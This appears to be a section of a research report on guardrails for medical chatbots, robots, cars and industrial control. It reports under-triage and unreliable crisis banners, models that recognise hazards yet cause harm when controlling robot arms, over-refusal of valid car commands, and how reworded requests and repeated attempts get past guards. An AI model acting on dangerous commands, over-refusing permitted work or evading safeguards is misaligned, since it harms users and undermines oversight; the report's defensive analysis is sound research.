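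ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The figure comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the results by condition, including those for four classic emergencies tested separately.

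| Emergency | Missed, symptoms only | Missed, with test results |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six emergencies, ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 192, or 17%. Both 52% and 17% depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither is a good estimate of how often it would miss a real emergency. The results do show that it recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but often missed an asthma attack that could become one.

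A guard might catch some of these errors by comparing the danger signs mentioned in an answer with the urgency of its advice, and escalating when they don't match. In one asthma response, for example, ChatGPT Health described slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but reassured the patient, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. The study did not test such a guard.

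### How far the test format explains the misses

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected to the method, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". OpenAI also told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while work on its safety continued.

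The prompt did forbid such a conversation by telling ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one option even if it would normally ask a question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving the same cases to six other models in four formats. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

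| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation and a confidence rating | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| As a patient would write it | Free text | 50.0% |
| As a patient would write it | One letter only | 20.8% |

The format clearly affects the result, but free text made the result worse, partly because of how the study scored free-text answers. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high. LLM judges put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category because the scale had no same-day option. A doctor who reviewed two such answers considered them safe.

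About 60% of all free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. A single-message test can't show whether the patient would have ended up in the right place.

These results support OpenAI's point that the format matters, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test it in their region, where it wasn't available. The asthma case without test results was also hard for the other models, which recommended the emergency department in only 4 of 12 attempts with the original prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' reviewing doctor doubted that this patient needed emergency care, but the three doctors in the original study, who used published guidelines, agreed that he did.

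LLMs could also do worse in real conversations than in the test. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study in which LLMs gave accurate triage advice on their own but did much worse when ordinary people supplied the information. People left out details or misunderstood the first answer.

Later tests of other chatbots suggest that the problem persists. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk responses about breathing problems, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each figure comes from only 50 responses. The tests also used different questions, so the results can't show whether ChatGPT Health has improved since January.

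### An unreliable crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with messages about a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 attempts when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none when they added normal laboratory results.

OpenAI's objection to the format doesn't explain this difference, since both versions required the same answer format. Normal blood tests also don't indicate whether someone is likely to take an overdose.

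One other patient in the original 30 scenarios had suicidal thoughts, and the researchers then added five more such scenarios. Across all seven, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses (18%). It never appeared in four of the scenarios.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts give only weak support for this. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had a suicide method in mind and in 23 of 96 to patients who had active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 23 came from one scenario, about a patient whose antidepressants had failed. Adding test results to this scenario raised the count from 7 of 16 responses to all 16.

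The study therefore shows that the banner was unreliable, but it does not establish that the banner generally appears less often when the danger is greater, or that normal test results always suppress it.

### Why irrelevant details can stop a trigger

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner from the outside, so they couldn't see why it failed. One possible cause is dilution. Suppose a guard averages a danger score over the tokens in a message and shows a banner if the average is above 0.5. In a 40-token message, 10 tokens describe the overdose and score 4 each, and the rest score 0. The average is 1.0, so the banner appears. If the patient adds 160 tokens of laboratory results that score 0, the average falls to 0.2 and the banner disappears, although the patient is in the same danger.

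Scoring each sentence separately and using the highest score would prevent this, but a long message would then have more chances to cause a false alarm.

Another possible cause is the training data. If most training messages with laboratory results were requests to explain them, a guard could learn to treat any such message as routine. It could also learn to take the word "normal" as reassurance. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because test results made the banner appear more often for one patient.

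Other medical systems have a similar weakness. When Wu and colleagues changed details that should not have affected the advice, every model they tested did worse.

Before release, developers can take messages that should trigger the guard, add laboratory results, a long medical history or a friend's reassurance, and check that the guard still responds. These additions don't change the correct response, so the new messages need no new labels. A sensible rule is that one clear sign of danger should trigger the guard, whatever else the message contains.

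### What to do instead of blocking

A guard that recognises a crisis shouldn't simply block the conversation, because the user may have nowhere else to turn. Apple's guardrails had this effect when they blocked one app's check for distress.

**Showing resources** does little harm when the guard is wrong, so the threshold can be very low. If failing to show a helpline to someone in crisis is 999 times as bad as showing it unnecessarily, the earlier rule for setting thresholds says to show it whenever the probability of a crisis is above 0.1%. The helpline can appear above the answer, so the user still gets the answer if the alarm is false.

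The system should respond to emergencies with a prewritten message, preferably one written by clinicians. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. A prewritten message would include every necessary part each time.

Asking the patient a question helps when the right advice depends on a missing fact, such as whether their asthma is getting worse. Before asking, the system should tell them when to call an ambulance, because they may never answer.

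**Handing over to a person** is appropriate when the danger is serious or the guard can't resolve the case, but it requires someone to be available. A phone without an internet connection can still offer to dial an emergency number if it has a mobile signal.

A person won't catch everything either. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors wrote better treatment plans with help from GPT-5.4, but they often left out good recommendations it had given them. A person working with an LLM can still do better than a person working alone. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study in which pharmacists with an LLM were 1.5 times as good at detecting serious harm as pharmacists without one.

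A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to when to escalate a conversation. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. A system that escalated only when confidence was lower would have missed all 23. Escalating whenever a message contains particular danger signs would be safer.

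### Turning clinicians' judgement into rules

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, took this approach with mental-health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled four rules for a chatbot's replies:

- If the user is in crisis or talks about self-harm, the reply must include a crisis resource.
- If the user's distress or difficulty functioning is at least moderate, the reply must recommend a licensed professional.
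- The reply must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not approve of the behaviour or give a numeric target.

The guardrail needs 16 facts about the conversation to apply the rules. An LLM determines 15 of them, such as whether the user mentions a means of suicide. A simple text search determines the last, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the US emergency number. Ordinary code then applies the rules, so the same facts always produce the same verdict.

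Any one of four danger signs makes the case a crisis, regardless of the other facts. Normal laboratory results couldn't override a danger sign at this stage, but they could still mislead the LLM that checks for one.

Lyu and colleagues used a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to prove seven properties of the rules. They also checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. These checks show that the rules are consistent with each other, but not that the LLM gets the facts right.

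They compared the guardrail with a judge, the same LLM reading the same rules and giving its verdict directly.

| Result | Rules guardrail | LLM judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| False crisis alarms, out of 81 | 39 | 23 |
| Missed violations of the crisis rule, out of 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Replies blocked in harmless conversations, out of 50 | 22 | 4 |
| Demands for a crisis resource already in the reply, out of 65 | 0 | 55 |

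When Lyu and colleagues asked the LLM that had judged those 55 replies whether each one contained a crisis resource, it answered yes for 54 of them. It could detect the resource but did not take it into account when judging the reply. A text search avoids this error with almost no compute, although it only shows that a crisis number is present, not that the reply uses it helpfully.

On the other measures, the judge did as well or better. The rules guardrail raised more false alarms, mainly because it assumes the more dangerous possibility when the LLM can't determine a fact. On 500 health prompts that other guards had mostly judged harmless, the guardrail blocked 80 replies (16%), added a referral to 364 and left 56 unchanged.

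An earlier version had blocked only 6% of the same replies. Unlike an ordinary guard model, the guardrail records the facts behind each verdict, so Lyu and colleagues could trace most of the increase to a reworded question about acute distress. The LLM often failed to answer that question in the required form.

They also calculated the effect of other ways to handle missing facts. Treating them as absent would have reduced the blocks to 24, while sending every uncertain case to a person would have required reviewing 431 of the 500. The clinicians saw these results and kept the cautious setting. There is no evidence on whether this setting catches crises that the others would miss. Lyu and colleagues consider the guardrail not ready for users.

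The guardrail replaces a blocked reply with a stock message, so the user loses the answer. Many of these false alarms would matter less if it added a helpline to the reply instead.

The rules would run easily on a phone, but the LLM that supplies the facts wouldn't, because its 70 billion parameters need about 70 GB of memory at 8 bits each. A smaller model would probably leave more facts uncertain, and with the cautious setting each uncertain fact can cause another false alarm.

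### What the law requires in a crisis

Some US states now require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. As enacted, it bars operators from offering such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. New York has required a similar protocol since November 2025.

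Neither law clearly covers a clinic's assistant or a feature like ChatGPT Health, because both define the chatbots they cover by the relationship they can form with a user, not by medical use. Developers of medical chatbots should still include a crisis response, since people will mention suicidal thoughts whatever the product is for.

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count leaves out users who needed a referral and didn't get one. An operator could report a large total even if its crisis banner disappears when a user pastes in normal blood results. Regulators would learn more from tests that measure what share of a standard set of crisis messages triggers a referral, with and without irrelevant details.

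## Checking the actions of robots, vehicles and industrial equipment

A guard for a machine has to judge what an action would do in a particular place. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a living room with a scented candle, a lighter, a coffee table and curtains by the window. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. A text filter would not flag either instruction.

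Whether a command is safe can also depend on the state of the machine. Unlocking a car's doors is routine when the car is parked but dangerous at highway speed, and a guard that checks only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

GuardianBench has 1,512 household scenes, each with one safe and one unsafe instruction. Three LLM judges that saw only the text rated the great majority of both kinds harmless. Thirteen vision-language models, which were given the image as well as the text, still caught only 30.1% of the unsafe instructions on average and approved 88.1% of the safe ones. They judged both instructions for a scene correctly 24.1% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

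An image generator made these scenes. On 50 real photographs, models caught 64.4% of the unsafe instructions, but the photographs were visually simpler.

### Recognising a danger and acting on it

Newer models recognise more dangers, but often only when asked about them. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in 91 simulated household scenes where following the instruction would cause harm. One instruction was to close a microwave while a cat was in the door's path. Each model first said whether the instruction was risky, without controlling anything. In a separate run, it controlled a robot arm and could refuse.

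| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |

(In the remaining runs, the model failed at the task or gave up for another reason.)

Across all twelve models, harm was about twice as common when only the image showed the danger (49.7%) as when the instruction stated it (25.2%). In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings lowered the overall harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%.

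These results are a good argument for a separate check. If GPT-6 Luna had answered the yes-or-no question before each task, and the system had blocked everything the model classified as risky, only 4.4% of the dangerous instructions would have got through. But this figure combines two experiments and doesn't account for false alarms.

False alarms can be very common. *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 329 real images, each paired with an action, and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky. The paper also introduced two guard models for robots, with 2 and 4 billion parameters. It describes them as competitive with much larger models, but the larger models also did poorly. On a balanced sample, both guards were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-5.1 was right 55.5% of the time, and people were right 85.6% of the time.

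Models were too lenient in GuardianBench and too strict in the EMBGuard test, possibly because they judge how dangerous a scene looks more than what the action would do. Every GuardianBench scene looks safe before the robot acts. Many of the harmless cases in the EMBGuard test contain a visible hazard that the action avoids. For example, the robot moves a power strip away from a plant instead of watering the plant above it.

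### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, split the work between an LLM and conventional software. Their guardrail, RoboGuard, works in five steps:

1. Before the robot starts, a designer writes general safety rules and lists the robot's commands. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
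2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of the regions it can enter, the objects in them and the paths between them.
3. An LLM reads the rules and the map and works out, step by step, which actions would break a rule in these surroundings. It never sees the user's request, so the wording of the request can't mislead it.
4. The LLM writes these restrictions in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over a sequence of steps.
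5. Conventional software compares the main model's plan with the restrictions and corrects the plan if it breaks one.

Suppose region 1 is a construction area. The restriction is

G(!goto(region_1))

G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not", so the robot must never go to region 1. A rule against blocking an exit needs another symbol, F, which means "eventually":

G(goto(exit) → F(!goto(exit)))

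One rule is that whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must eventually do something else. The rule sets no deadline, so a robot could block the exit for ten minutes before leaving and still satisfy it.

The software turns the restrictions into a finite-state machine, a diagram of permitted and forbidden states, and traces the plan through it. If the plan is to visit region 2 and then region 1, the second step breaks the rule and the plan fails. Ravichandran and colleagues say the corrected plan follows the original as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm is simpler and either keeps the whole plan or falls back on the safety restrictions.

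The tests of RoboGuard used requests for seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into someone. In simulation, the main model alone produced unsafe plans for only 1.3% of plainly worded requests, because it refused the rest. When the wording was designed to get past those refusals, the rate was 92.3% without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. On a real Clearpath Jackal wheeled robot, RoboGuard cut the rate for such requests from 100% to zero. RoboGuard didn't stop any of the safe tasks.

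The real-robot test is good evidence that the method works outside a simulator, but it covered only 35 harmful requests and 10 safe ones. The safe tasks were also easy to recognise, such as finding a chair or inspecting a plant. The tests don't show how often RoboGuard would catch a normally harmless request that is dangerous in a particular place, like the one about the candle.

Each RoboGuard check takes one LLM call and about 4,330 tokens. Ravichandran and colleagues don't give the time in seconds, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, places RoboGuard in a slow loop that runs about once per second. At that rate, a robot moving at walking pace would travel about 1.4 metres between checks. Leaving out the step-by-step reasoning could save time, but in one set of tests it raised the rate of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%.

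### When the map or the restriction is wrong

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's final plan always obeys the restrictions, whatever the main model proposes. The proof doesn't show that the restrictions are right, and the researchers trace RoboGuard's failures to the LLM that writes the restrictions. That LLM sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

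An error in the map is harder to correct, because every later step relies on it. In one example, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a restriction that kept the robot away from them. Someone the sensors missed would have had no protection. EMBGuard has the same weakness, since it can't flag a lit stove outside the camera's view.

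These errors add up. If the map includes 95% of the people nearby, and the LLM writes the right restriction for 98% of those, RoboGuard protects only 93% of them even though its logic is perfect. (These percentages are invented.)

Engineers can write and test the rules before the robot starts when the dangers are known in advance. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors that block actions such as a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. A chemist could review such a rule beforehand, but the monitor would still need data on what each container holds.

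RoboGuard also checks a plan, not the movement that follows. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts this with continuous control that can also recover when something goes wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on the physics of the movement. A rule that forbids a region doesn't account for the robot's stopping distance.

### Delay as distance

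The distance a machine covers while it waits for a check is

distance = speed × delay

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 9 metres if a guard's check takes 300 milliseconds, and 90 metres if it takes 3 seconds. Braking from that speed at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres, so the slower check would more than double the stopping distance. A car therefore can't wait for a language model before braking for a sudden obstacle.

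### A simple controller that overrules a complex one

Engineers had a solution to this problem before LLMs existed. In the Simplex architecture, a simple controller takes over when a complex one is about to do something dangerous. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers safely on critical systems. It has three parts:

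- **The complex controller** performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe.
- **The safety controller** does only what is needed to avoid danger, so engineers can verify it.
- **The monitor** decides which of the two is in charge.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a single fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

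The monitor has to switch while the safety controller can still prevent the accident. One method, described in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), is to check what would happen if the complex controller stayed in charge for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the complex controller can stay in charge if

v × t + v² / (2a) < d

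Here v is the car's speed, a is its braking deceleration, t is the interval between checks and d is the distance to the obstacle. The formula assumes that the car doesn't speed up during the interval. At 30 metres per second, with a check every 50 milliseconds and the same deceleration as before, the left side is 1.5 + 64.3, or about 66 metres, so the monitor brakes if the obstacle is closer than that.

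The complex controller's response time doesn't appear in the formula. An LLM could take ten seconds to answer, or answer with nonsense, and the monitor would still brake at 66 metres, so the pattern suits slow or unpredictable models. If the LLM were the monitor and took 3 seconds per check, the car would have to brake for anything within 154 metres, which would cause many unnecessary stops.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems built on large models because tests before deployment can't cover every situation. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the idea to high-level commands. A monitor checks, for instance, whether a command would take the car into a restricted area. If the monitor rejects the command, a fallback controller takes over.

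Proving before use that the safety controller is correct can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, their method provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

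*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the pattern's guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safety controller themselves run correctly. The pattern also requires a safe action to take, and stopping is safer for a robot arm than for a car in fast traffic.

A monitor that measures distances also misses some dangers, such as a robot placing a medicine bottle within a baby's reach. Chang and colleagues' models did worst on poisoning risks of this kind, causing harm in 61.1% of runs. But this danger doesn't require a millisecond reaction, so a slower guard has time to check the task before the arm moves. A household robot therefore needs both a slow check on what the task means and a fast check on how the robot moves.

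### How fast the checks run

Many robot arms receive 20 commands per second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each step. Some run on vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. RoboGuard and EMBGuard can't easily check these models because they produce no written plan to read, so a filter has to check the movements themselves.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that steers a robot arm around obstacles. It adds 49.3 milliseconds per step on average, so a slightly slower step would miss the 50-millisecond deadline. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that accepts safety constraints in ordinary language. It takes about 43 milliseconds when it replaces an unsafe movement outright. Another mode, which looks for a safe movement close to the original, takes more than four times the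 50-millisecond limit. The simulator paused while the filter ran, but a real robot's surroundings could change during that time.

Running a robot's safety shield separately from its learned system helps because only the shield has to meet the deadline for the robot to stay safe. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) measured both on a robot's own computer. The learned system had a median delay of 590 milliseconds per decision, while the shield took 14 milliseconds.

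*SENTIL* (2026) reports the best road test, though its monitor checked the vehicle rather than a language model. The monitor ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and inexpensive computer, and checked 60 safety rules during two hours of driving on public roads. It took 9.57 milliseconds on average and always met its 11.76-millisecond deadline.

One of the slower guards, which watches video of household robots, took 3.10 seconds in *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026). The table shows how far a machine would travel during some of these checks.

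| Check | Delay | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SENTIL's rule monitor | 9.57 ms | 1 cm | 0.3 m |
| Safety shield on a robot | 14 ms | 1.4 cm | 0.4 m |
| Filter with constraints in words | 43 ms | 4.3 cm | 1.3 m |
| EMBGuard, 2 billion parameters | 535 ms | 54 cm | 16 m |
| Household video guard | 3.10 s | 3.1 m | 93 m |

(Only SENTIL ran in a car. The last column shows why the slower checks would be unsuitable for one.)

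### Voice commands in cars

Carmakers including Mercedes-Benz and BMW are adding LLMs to their voice assistants. In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM can decide which commands a car should carry out. They wrote 202 scenarios that specify the command, the speaker, the car's state and the available functions. For each scenario, the LLM chose one of seven decisions, such as carrying out the command, refusing it or asking for confirmation. For example, if someone asks to turn off lane assist at highway speed, the right decision is to leave it to the driver.

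Three larger models, which ran on remote servers, each wrongly carried out two or three of the 161 commands that called for another decision. Two smaller models that ran locally did worse. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly carried out 22 (13.7%). Llama 3.2 3B wrongly carried out only six, but it refused 41.5% of the valid commands and missed half of the 16 emergencies. A car without a connection would have to use a model that runs locally.

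Afroze and colleagues conclude that none of the five models is suitable as the only safeguard, and call for an independent layer that checks permissions and the car's state before any function runs. For door locks, that layer could be a line of ordinary code that keeps the doors locked while the car is moving, however the LLM interprets the command.

The test used text scenarios and assumed that the car had understood the words and identified the speaker correctly, so errors could be more common in a real car. Fixed rules also can't answer every question. *DriveSafe* (2026), which lists 129 categories of risk for driving assistants, gives the example of a driver who asks whether they can overtake on the right. The answer depends on the country's traffic law.

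### Tests on real machines

Few tests of language models controlling machines use real hardware, and those that do are small. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) let general coding agents control a robot arm. In simulation, ordinary requests led to an unsafe result in 71% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. No model refused or asked for confirmation. They then ran five tasks on a real arm, two of them ordinary requests. One was to wipe an object with a wet tissue, and the object was a bare computer memory module. Each task was run only once, so the results show that such failures can happen on real hardware, but not how often.

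GPT-6 Astra never refused in these tests but refused 56.8% of the time in Chang and colleagues' scenes. One reason may be that a wet memory module is property damage, and the models Chang and colleagues tested refused only 18.9% of the time when the danger was to property.

Safety also limits what researchers can test. For its trials on a real robot arm, *HazardArena* (2026) replaced the baby with a soft mannequin and disconnected the power strip, while a person stood by with an emergency stop.

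RoboGuard's test of 35 harmful requests on the Jackal is the strongest hardware evidence for a guardrail that uses a language model. There appears to be no published field study of such a guardrail in a working factory, a production car or an occupied home, so the rates of missed dangers and unnecessary stops in everyday use are unknown.

### Guidance for industrial control

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on December 3, 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a dam or a water-treatment plant. The guidance advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can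 give operators plausible but false information.

The guidance notes that industrial companies typically use LLMs in their business networks and smaller predictive models closer to the machines. It warns that AI may be too slow for the strict timing of industrial control. It recommends limiting AI's control of equipment without a person involved, and returning to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs poorly.

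Human approval works for decisions that can wait, such as when to service a generator. It can't replace an automatic emergency stop, and CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The guidance is voluntary. Read strictly, its advice on safety decisions also covers guard models. If a machine can move whenever a guard model approves, the guard is making a safety decision. A guard fits the advice better if it can only trigger extra stops, in addition to a conventional safety system that works without it. It would still need a low false-positive rate, because false alarms can halt production and distract operators from real faults.

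## How much testing would show that a guardrail is reliable

CISA advises against letting LLMs make safety decisions because they may not be reliable enough. Safety engineers define "enough" with a number, and to check a guard against it they need an upper limit on how often the guard will fail in use. A benchmark score is hard to compare with that number because it describes how the guard did on a few hundred or a few thousand chosen cases.

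### What safety engineers require

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels by how often a function may fail. For a function that has to act at most once a year, each level limits the share of "demands" (occasions when the function has to act) on which it fails. For a function that has to act more often, each level limits failures per hour. The testing company Intertek (2026) lists both sets of limits.

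| Level | Rarely needed: failures must be below | Often needed: failures must be below |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 1 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 100 million hours |

A guard with 90% recall misses 1 unsafe case in 10, which puts it at the edge of level 1. Llama Guard 3 1B missed only 1.4% of openly dangerous medical requests, but WildGuard missed 11.6% of unsafe requests in one finance test and nearly half in one legal test.

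Even this comparison is generous, because most guards have to act far more than once a year. Suppose a guard receives one unsafe request a day and misses 10% of them. It fails about 0.004 times an hour, which is more than 400 times the hourly limit for level 1. Not every miss would do harm, but a guard that had to meet that limit by itself would need a recall of about 99.98%.

Good recall alone would not qualify a system. The *SIL Methodology Brochure* from ABB, an industrial equipment maker, explains that engineers must also consider the system's architecture, such as whether it has backup parts, and its "systematic capability", which concerns protection against design errors. The second requirement is difficult for guard models because, unlike a worn valve, which fails at random, a guard that misses a particular wording will usually miss it every time.

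### What a test without failures proves

If a guard fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a guardrail has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

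The rule works for both misses and false alarms. The table applies it to some of the perfect results in earlier sections.

| Test | Trials without failure | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoboGuard on a real robot, safe tasks | 10 | 30% |
| RoboGuard on a real robot, harmful requests | 35 | 8.6% |
| COGNIT-Guard live, legitimate questions | 48 | 6.3% |
| COGNIT-Guard on stored data, legitimate questions | 238 | 1.3% |

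(The rule slightly overstates the bound in small tests. The exact figure for 10 trials is 26%.)

The best hardware evidence for a guardrail that uses a language model is just enough for level 1, considering only failures per demand. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If one trial fails, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials in total.

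Good guards can also fail a small test that allows no misses. A guard that misses 5% of unsafe cases is well within the level 1 limit, but it has only a 21% chance of catching all 30 cases in a 30-case test. A larger test that allows some misses is fairer. If the same guard missed 15 of 300 cases, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 8%, which is still within the limit.

The developer has to set the threshold before the test. COGNIT-Guard's 238 clean results came at a threshold of 0.80, while 0.70 produced some false alarms on the same questions. Someone who chose 0.80 because it did best on those questions would need new questions to confirm the result.

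Uncertain labels also limit what a test can prove. When people relabelled cases from the PolicyGuard benchmark, they disagreed with about 10% of the original labels. A test with labels this uncertain can't distinguish a guard that fails 1 time in 100 from one that fails 1 time in 1,000, however many cases it contains.

### When the trials don't represent future use

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent and resemble the cases the guard will handle later. Medical tests often break the first assumption by reusing a few scenarios. ChatGPT Health recognised stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta in all 128 responses, so the rule would put its miss rate below 2.3%. But those responses cover only four conditions, and responses about the same condition tend to succeed or fail together. In the same study, ChatGPT Health missed 28 of 32 asthma attacks. If each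 condition counts as one trial, four successes are compatible with missing about half of all emergencies.

Ordinary use changes over time, for example when a hospital adopts a new drug or patients start pasting in photographs of their prescriptions. A test from before such a change doesn't include the new cases, so its upper bound doesn't apply to them.

Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for failures. If a guard catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten wordings has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. If the guard catches 99.9%, 1,000 automated attempts give about the same chance. The attacker can then reuse or publish the wording that worked, which may get past the guard nearly every time.

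No single failure rate describes how well a guard withstands attackers. The time or number of attempts a skilled team needed to get past it is more informative. IEC 61508 doesn't solve this problem. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a draft of the standard's next edition from the British standards body BSI, requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but it leaves protective measures to separate security standards.

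### Why layers don't simply multiply

A developer whose guard misses too much might add a second one. If each misses 10% of unsafe requests, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect both to miss only 1%. The correct calculation is

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful content will together miss 1% only if the second does as well on the first guard's misses as on everything else. If the second guard misses half of them, the pair misses 5%. If both guards miss the same content, the pair still misses 10%.

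Some requests are harder for every guard, and this alone makes their errors dependent. Suppose 80% of unsafe requests are plain and 20% are disguised, and two guards err independently within each group.

| Requests | Share of all unsafe requests | Each guard misses | Both miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 80% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Disguised | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Together, the two guards miss more than three times as many requests as you would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates. An attacker who sends only disguised requests gets 16% of them past both.

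The jailbreak benchmark by Wang and colleagues, described in the first section, gives a rough measure of this effect for a guard and a main model. Without a guardrail, 23.7% of attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama Guard let 70.4% of attacks through, so if the two models' errors were independent, 0.237 × 0.704, or 16.7%, of attacks would have succeeded against both. The actual rate was 22.7%. For GuardReasoner, the same calculation predicts 6.6%, but 13.5% succeeded, about twice as many. The attacks that fooled the main model evidently tended to fool the guards too.

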